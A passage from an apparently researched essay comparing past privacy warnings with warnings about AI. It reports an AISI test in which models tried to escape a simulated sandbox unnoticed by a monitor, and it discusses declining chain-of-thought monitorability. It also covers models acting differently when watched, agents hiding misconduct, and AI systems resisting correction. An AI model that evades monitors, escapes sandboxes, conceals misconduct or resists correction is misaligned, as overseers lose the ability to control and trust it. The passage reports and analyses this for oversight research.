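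AISI also told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a system can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

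These results show what models can do when told to, and AISI had no figures on how often they behave this way in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives AISI's reason for concern: "Alignment is not solved." OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models advance, because it found that improvements in basic training help OpenAI's own models reason without writing.

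AISI measures whether the conditions for a predicted harm are developing, so its findings can count for or against a warning before any disaster happens. This is a better way to test an early warning than Westin and Baker had. They looked for merged files, but they could also have tracked whether the conditions for merging were developing by measuring how quickly storage costs were falling and how many agencies used the Social Security number.

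Losing control of an AI system isn't unlikely just because nobody wants it. Companies gain from giving agents more freedom and releasing products quickly, while much of the harm from a failure would fall on other people. The problem also doesn't seem limited to one company, since The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI developers.

The strongest evidence against the warning would be a finding that more capable models cheat less, even when outside investigators give them impossible tasks and strong reasons to cheat. The warning would also be weakened if experiments showed that the July behavior disappeared once the impossible tasks were removed, or if monitors kept catching nearly all serious misconduct as models improved. The lack of a catastrophe so far is much weaker evidence, because the warning is mainly about systems more capable than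 today's.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Gallagher's warning about linked files took more than half a century to come true for the whole population. By contrast, most people have recently expected too little progress in AI, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) were furthest off. AI experts did better, and company leaders expected slightly too much.

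Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94 percent by September.

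Todd's comparison is useful, but it covers a short period and the forecasting errors are not independent. AI progress sped up after 2024, so anyone who expected a return to the older trend would have underestimated it on many measures at once. Forecasters did not always underestimate progress. In Epoch AI's survey, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent.

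People on every side were overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini describes asking people for ranges that they were 90 percent sure would contain the right answer. On one question, the ranges were so narrow and so different that at most half could be right, whatever happened.

AI forecasters have also been too optimistic. In 1965, the year of the data center proposal, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, found that such hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that popular accounts tend to exaggerate it. Neither the old errors nor the recent ones show how fast AI will improve.

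Faster progress also does not confirm forecasts of harm. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. The privacy record shows how far effects can lag behind technical progress. Computers improved far more than even Paul Baran had predicted, but officials became able to check almost the whole population at once only in 2025.

The gap may be shorter for the two AI warnings. A criminal who wants to use AI does not need a new law or an agreement between agencies. With loss of control, the capability is part of the danger, since a system that can evade a monitor faces one less barrier. Unexpectedly fast progress also gives people less time to prepare. Congress had eight years between Gallagher's first hearings and the Privacy Act, while in AISI's test the share of unnoticed escapes was roughly three times as high for a 2026 model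 as for earlier models.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The privacy record is a better guide to warnings about AI cyberattacks than to warnings about loss of control. In both privacy and cybercrime, people cause the harm, the harm builds up over years, and society can learn from the first victims. Courts can punish a thief or order an agency to stop sharing files. Some privacy harms are permanent, because nobody can take back a stolen fingerprint or give Evelyn Houser the job she did not get in 2010. But others were at least partly reversible. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records, and Parliament overturned most of the convictions of British branch managers.

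The gravest warnings about AI describe a system that acts on its own and causes harm that people cannot undo. Free societies have survived with large data banks, but no earlier data bank could resist correction, so their survival is weak evidence about whether people could regain control of an AI system like this. Laws may also work less well on AI. The threat of prison or a fine can deter an official, but developers have to limit an AI system through its training, restrictions on its access, and monitoring.

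Westin worried in 1974 that data banks would become expensive to change. If an AI system could prevent people from changing it, waiting too long would leave them with no remedy at any price, so waiting for proof would be riskier than it was with data banks. This strengthens the case for precautions that people can adjust later, such as better monitoring, but it does not make the feared event more likely.

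AI warnings are in one respect easier to test than the privacy warnings were. Researchers can put an AI system in a simulated environment, give it an opportunity to misbehave and count how often it does, whereas nobody could run an experiment to see whether a data bank would turn a democracy into a police state. The simulations are less reliable if a system behaves differently when someone is watching, and AISI found that models sometimes do.

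Cotra fears that the July incident could be the last clear warning, because future agents may hide misconduct better and companies may cover up problems. She could be right, but an argument that treats both visible misconduct and its absence as signs of danger would be impossible to refute. To make it testable, people outside the companies need enough access to tell a well-behaved system from one that hides its misconduct. METR has asked companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations.
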